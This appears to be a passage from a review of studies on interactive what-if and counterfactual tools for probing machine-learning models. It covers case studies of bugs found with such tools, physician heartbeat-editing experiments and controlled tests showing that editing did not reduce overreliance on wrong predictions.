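
| Fault | Forecast change | What the user must know to notice the fault |
|---|---|---|
| None | +6 | |
| The covariate never arrives, and the software always uses 5 | 0 | The covariate should matter |
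| The covariate arrives at half its value | +3 | The forecast should rise by about 6 |
| The software adds 4 to every forecast | +6 | The actual outcomes, because the forecast change is correct |

Unrealistic edits aren't a problem here either, because a feature that never reaches the model can't change the forecast, whatever its value. A flat plot doesn't prove there is a bug, though. The model may have learned to ignore the feature, perhaps because another input carries the same information. The researcher had to read the code to find out which explanation was right.

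The second case involved a software engineer with two versions of a model that predicts a patient's health measurement from an earlier one. The engineer noticed that the older version almost always gave higher predictions, then plotted the training data and saw that the older version's target values were almost always higher than the earlier measurements. The code that prepared the data had swapped the first and last measurements, so the model "was just solving a different problem", as the engineer put it. The usual error metrics looked reasonable because the same code had prepared the test data.

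The engineer found this bug by comparing models and plotting data, and might well have missed it if they had edited an input instead. Suppose the measurement usually falls by 10% between visits. A correct model multiplies the earlier value by 0.9, while a model trained on swapped data multiplies it by about 1.11. If the user raises the earlier value by 10, the correct model's forecast rises by 9 and the other model's by about 11.1. Both forecasts move in the expected direction by a believable amount.

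In the third case, a group of MIT students studied stop-and-frisk practices in Boston. They trained a linear classifier on police records to predict whether officers would search or frisk the person they had stopped. The inputs included the person's age, race, gender and criminal record, the time and place, and the officer's name. The students had not planned to look closely at the officers. But for many records, the nearest counterfactual differed only in the officer, date and time, and they realized that changing the officer could flip the prediction. They concluded that the officer was the most important input.

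The What-If Tool's distance formula may have exaggerated this result, because it adds little distance for a change in a feature with many values, so the nearest counterfactual often differs in such a feature. If 500 officers had made equal numbers of stops, a different officer would add only 0.002 to the distance, while a different gender would add at least 0.5. A fairer comparison would change only the officer in each record, count the predictions that flip, and do the same for each of the other inputs.

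Even a fair comparison would not show that the classifier was wrong, because the students built it to imitate police decisions, and officers may really have differed in how often they searched people. The comparison also would not show that replacing an officer would change the number of searches, since officers may have had different duties.

All three cases are successes, and Wexler and colleagues don't say how many users found nothing or wasted time on a false alarm. The tool had many other users during its development. Four teams and eight individuals at the company tried an early version, five beginners attended one workshop, and more than 70 people attended another. The cases show that probing can help users find a real bug, but not how often this happens.

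### Freight traders and a missed diagnosis

Xu and colleagues asked three freight traders to try their tool on the Brazilian flood scenario. All three followed the same script, which specified which series to edit and by how much. The forecast shipping rate fell, as predicted in the script. The final step was to look for empty ships near Brazil that a trader might charter cheaply.

Xu and colleagues conclude that the tool lets users "accurately capture freight index changes", but they report no comparison with actual rates. If the models' responses had been five times too large, the traders could have completed the same steps and been just as satisfied. The script mentions an earlier dam disaster in Brazil that affected rates on the same route. As a rough check, the researchers could have entered the fall in loadings after that disaster and compared the forecast change with the actual change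 in rates.

The RetainVis paper demonstrates its tool through a fictional analyst working with real medical records. The analyst finds a patient who later developed heart failure but whose predicted risk was only 0.076. The patient's history included serious injuries, which the analyst suspects caused the error. The analyst deletes the injuries and the related drugs, moves some visits closer together, and tells the software to give more weight to high blood pressure and several other codes. The software then retrains the model, and the predicted risk rises to 0.600.

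This result combines an edit to the input with a change to the model, and Kwon and colleagues don't report what the edit did alone, so it can't show whether the injuries caused the low score. The analyst also knew the correct answer and made changes until the prediction moved toward it, which is easier than spotting a wrong prediction in advance. One of the medical experts who advised on the tool doubted that busy doctors would benefit from such detailed information, since they would also have to check it.

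### Physicians editing heartbeats

*Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs* (Suresh, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) measured how often people accepted wrong predictions. Eleven physicians and three medical students each looked at recordings of single heartbeats, along with a neural network's classification of each beat as normal or as one of three abnormal kinds. The network was right 98.3% of the time overall, but only about 70% of the time for two of the abnormal kinds, which were rare in its training data.

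Participants used three displays, with 12 heartbeats each:

- The *baseline* display highlighted the parts of the recording that most influenced the prediction, and gave the predicted probability.
- The *neighbors* display showed the 50 training examples that the network treated as most similar, with their correct labels.
- The *neighbors and editor* display also let participants stretch, compress, amplify or dampen all or part of the heartbeat and see how the neighbors changed.

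The researchers chose the heartbeats so that four of the 12 predictions in each set were wrong. The last column of the table combines the two agreement rates, counting a response as appropriate if the participant accepted a correct prediction or did not accept a wrong one.

| Display | Agreed with correct predictions | Agreed with wrong predictions | Appropriate responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 64% | 73% | 52% |
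| Neighbors | 70% | 48% | 64% |
| Neighbors and editor | 67% | 50% | 61% |

With the baseline display, participants agreed with wrong predictions more often than with correct ones. Seven of them began reasoning toward the right answer, but convinced themselves that the network's wrong answer was correct after seeing it. With the neighbors display, participants agreed with wrong predictions much less often. They often said they wanted more information about the patient rather than rejecting these predictions outright, which is a sensible response to an unreliable prediction.

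Adding the editor brought no further improvement. The difference between 48% and 50% is about one judgment out of 56, so it could easily be chance. The editor's effect is also hard to assess because participants always used it last, after seeing the baseline and neighbors displays in random order. By then they had more practice but may also have been more tired.

The participants' comments suggest why editing may not have helped. Ten of them used the editor to test a guess about how the network worked. One physician was unsure about a beat that the network had classified as ventricular ectopic, an early beat that starts in the heart's lower chambers. The physician thought the classification was due to the beat being narrow, and predicted that stretching the beat would change the classification to normal. The prediction was correct, and the physician became more confident that the original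 classification was right.

The edit confirmed the physician's guess about the network, but it did not confirm that the diagnosis was correct. Stretching the beat would have had the same effect if the network had wrongly learned to associate narrow beats with this class. Another participant gave what seems to be the opposite rule, that the main spike of a ventricular ectopic beat should be broad.

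The editor did raise useful doubts for some participants. One saw a small change turn an abnormal classification into a normal one and questioned whether the network could tell the two apart. Five participants made edits whose results they couldn't explain. Typically, they expected an edit to make the beat look more like an abnormal kind, but the network's neighbors became more normal. Suresh and colleagues attribute this to the small number of abnormal beats in the training data. Participants relied less on the network in these cases, which was appropriate because it was less accurate on abnormal beats, but they didn't learn why it had responded that way.

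The editor's four operations came from discussions with a cardiologist, so they matched how doctors think about a heartbeat. But stretching one part of a beat and amplifying another could still produce a shape that no heart makes, and the study did not measure how often this happened.

Participants also tended not to use the editor when the neighbors all looked alike, because they saw no need to check. They would therefore be unlikely to probe a wrong prediction if its neighbors were consistent. The medical students often couldn't think of anything to test.

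### Operators at a pulp mill

*Designing Explainable and Counterfactual-Based AI Interfaces for Operators in Process Industries* (Zhang, Methnani and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype built around a forecasting model trained on historical data from pulp production. The model predicts the Kappa value of wood pulp, which indicates how much lignin (the substance that binds wood fibers) is left in it. Operators aim for a value of about 30. When the forecast falls outside a range of 27 to 32, the prototype shows five similar situations from the plant's history with Kappa values inside that range. The prototype labels these situations counterfactuals, but users can't edit the input and rerun the model.

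Five operators tried the prototype in February 2024. With help from a facilitator, they answered questions about what the charts showed, then investigated a forecast and suggested possible causes and remedies. In a survey afterwards, four rated their understanding of the counterfactuals 6 on a seven-point scale, and all five gave the same rating for the chart of feature importance. Four preferred having both. Three said that the counterfactuals alone helped them work out what to adjust, and one said that both did.

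The prototype had a serious error during these tests: some sensor names didn't match the data. The researchers told the operators about the error and asked them to treat the prototype as a mock-up. The high ratings therefore show that operators could follow the display, but not that they understood why the model made its forecast. The study also didn't measure whether they could recognize a wrong forecast or whether their proposed adjustments would have worked.

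The interviews are more informative. Operators already searched old records for similar situations when something went wrong, sometimes as far back as a year, so the historical examples suited their way of working. But before accepting an example as similar, they wanted to know more about it, including its date and any outside influences. Someone who edits a sensor reading by hand also lacks context, because the other conditions that would have accompanied the new reading are missing.

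### Controlled experiments

Controlled experiments can separate the effect of an explanation or editor from the effects of practice and expectation, but they are rare. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) cites a count in which only 7% of papers proposing counterfactual methods included a user test.

Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) test input editing most directly, in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*. They recruited 1,296 people online for each of three tasks. In two tasks, participants predicted whether a defendant would break the terms of release or commit another crime. In the third, they guessed a person's profession from a short biography. A simple linear model helped with each task.

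Participants in the static version saw the model's prediction with the important features highlighted. Those in the interactive version could also change a defendant's details with sliders and menus, or delete words from a biography, and see the new prediction. Some participants had this help only during practice, and others had it throughout. Everyone then judged 20 cases, half of which differed from the training data. In the defendant task, those cases involved people younger than anyone in the training data.

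The interactive version did not make people more accurate in any task, and it did not make them less likely to agree with wrong predictions. In one of the defendant tasks, people who could edit throughout agreed with wrong predictions most often, though not significantly more often than people who used the static version. Yet in both defendant tasks, people who could edit throughout were more likely to say the model's help was useful.

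Editing may also have drawn attention to the wrong inputs. In one defendant task, people who used the interactive version more often named age and type of offense as important to their decisions, and less often named prior convictions, even though prior convictions predicted the outcome better. In the other defendant task, they named race and sex more often. Liu and colleagues suggest that editing may reinforce people's existing biases.

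With 216 people in each version of each task, the experiment would probably have detected a substantial benefit. But the result may not apply directly to developers who probe forecasting models, because the participants were not experts in the subject or in machine learning, and they were making decisions, not looking for bugs. The model was also linear, and the interactive version listed its coefficients, so editing an input could show little that the list did not. Editing an input to a nonlinear model might reveal more.

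In a pilot study with 15 people, some hardly used the editor, while others spent a long time with it. One participant said, "I know how it works, but I don't know what I should do." Before the main experiment, the researchers added a video example and a reminder to use the editor.

Röber and colleagues tested counterfactual explanations that people could read but not edit. Their 236 participants estimated house prices with the help of a model. One group received no explanation, another received feature importance scores, and a third received a single counterfactual, such as the floor area at which the model would predict a higher price. The last group received a range of values for each feature instead of a single one.

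In the first round, participants saw the model's prediction before giving their own estimate of the price. Only the group shown ranges made significantly smaller errors than the group shown no explanation. The group shown single counterfactuals also made smaller errors, but the difference could have been chance. Röber and colleagues describe ranges as clearly superior, but they found no significant difference between the types of explanation, so the evidence that ranges beat single counterfactuals is weak.

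In the next round, participants had to guess what the model would predict for new houses, and none of the explanations helped. Someone who can't anticipate what a model normally does will have trouble noticing when it behaves abnormally, which makes faults harder to find.

In the last round, participants chose between the model's estimate and their own. Those who had received ranges chose the model more often when they could see all the details of the house. This was probably a good choice on average, since people tended to make larger errors than the model. But the result doesn't show that they could tell the model's good predictions from its bad ones, and greater reliance is harmful when the prediction is wrong.

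Other work has found harmful reliance on models. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He and Aishwarya, 2025) compared a dashboard of explanations with a conversational assistant. The assistant increased users' understanding and trust, but both groups relied on the model too much, and a version of the assistant powered by a large language model increased this overreliance. The paper suggests that the explanations gave users an illusion of understanding. The physician who correctly predicted the effect of stretching a heartbeat may have had a similar illusion.

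Automatic scores can't replace tests with people. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) compared standard scores for counterfactual examples with people's ratings on three datasets. The scores missed important aspects of what people considered a good explanation. People's ratings also have limits, because users can find a tool helpful without making better decisions, as the experiment by Liu and colleagues shows.

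Users may find time series even harder. *What-If Explanations Over Time* (2026), a survey of counterfactual methods for classifying time series, notes that people find a line on a chart harder to interpret than an image, and that an unrealistic example may make them lose trust in the model. It also finds that research has mostly focused on algorithms and paid little attention to users.

A fair test of a what-if editor for forecasting would use past forecasts with known outcomes, some accurate and some badly wrong because of a known fault. Half the participants would have the editor and half would not, and all would have the same time and background information. The researchers would count how many faulty forecasts each group caught and how many sound ones it rejected, because people who rejected every forecast would also catch all the faulty ones.
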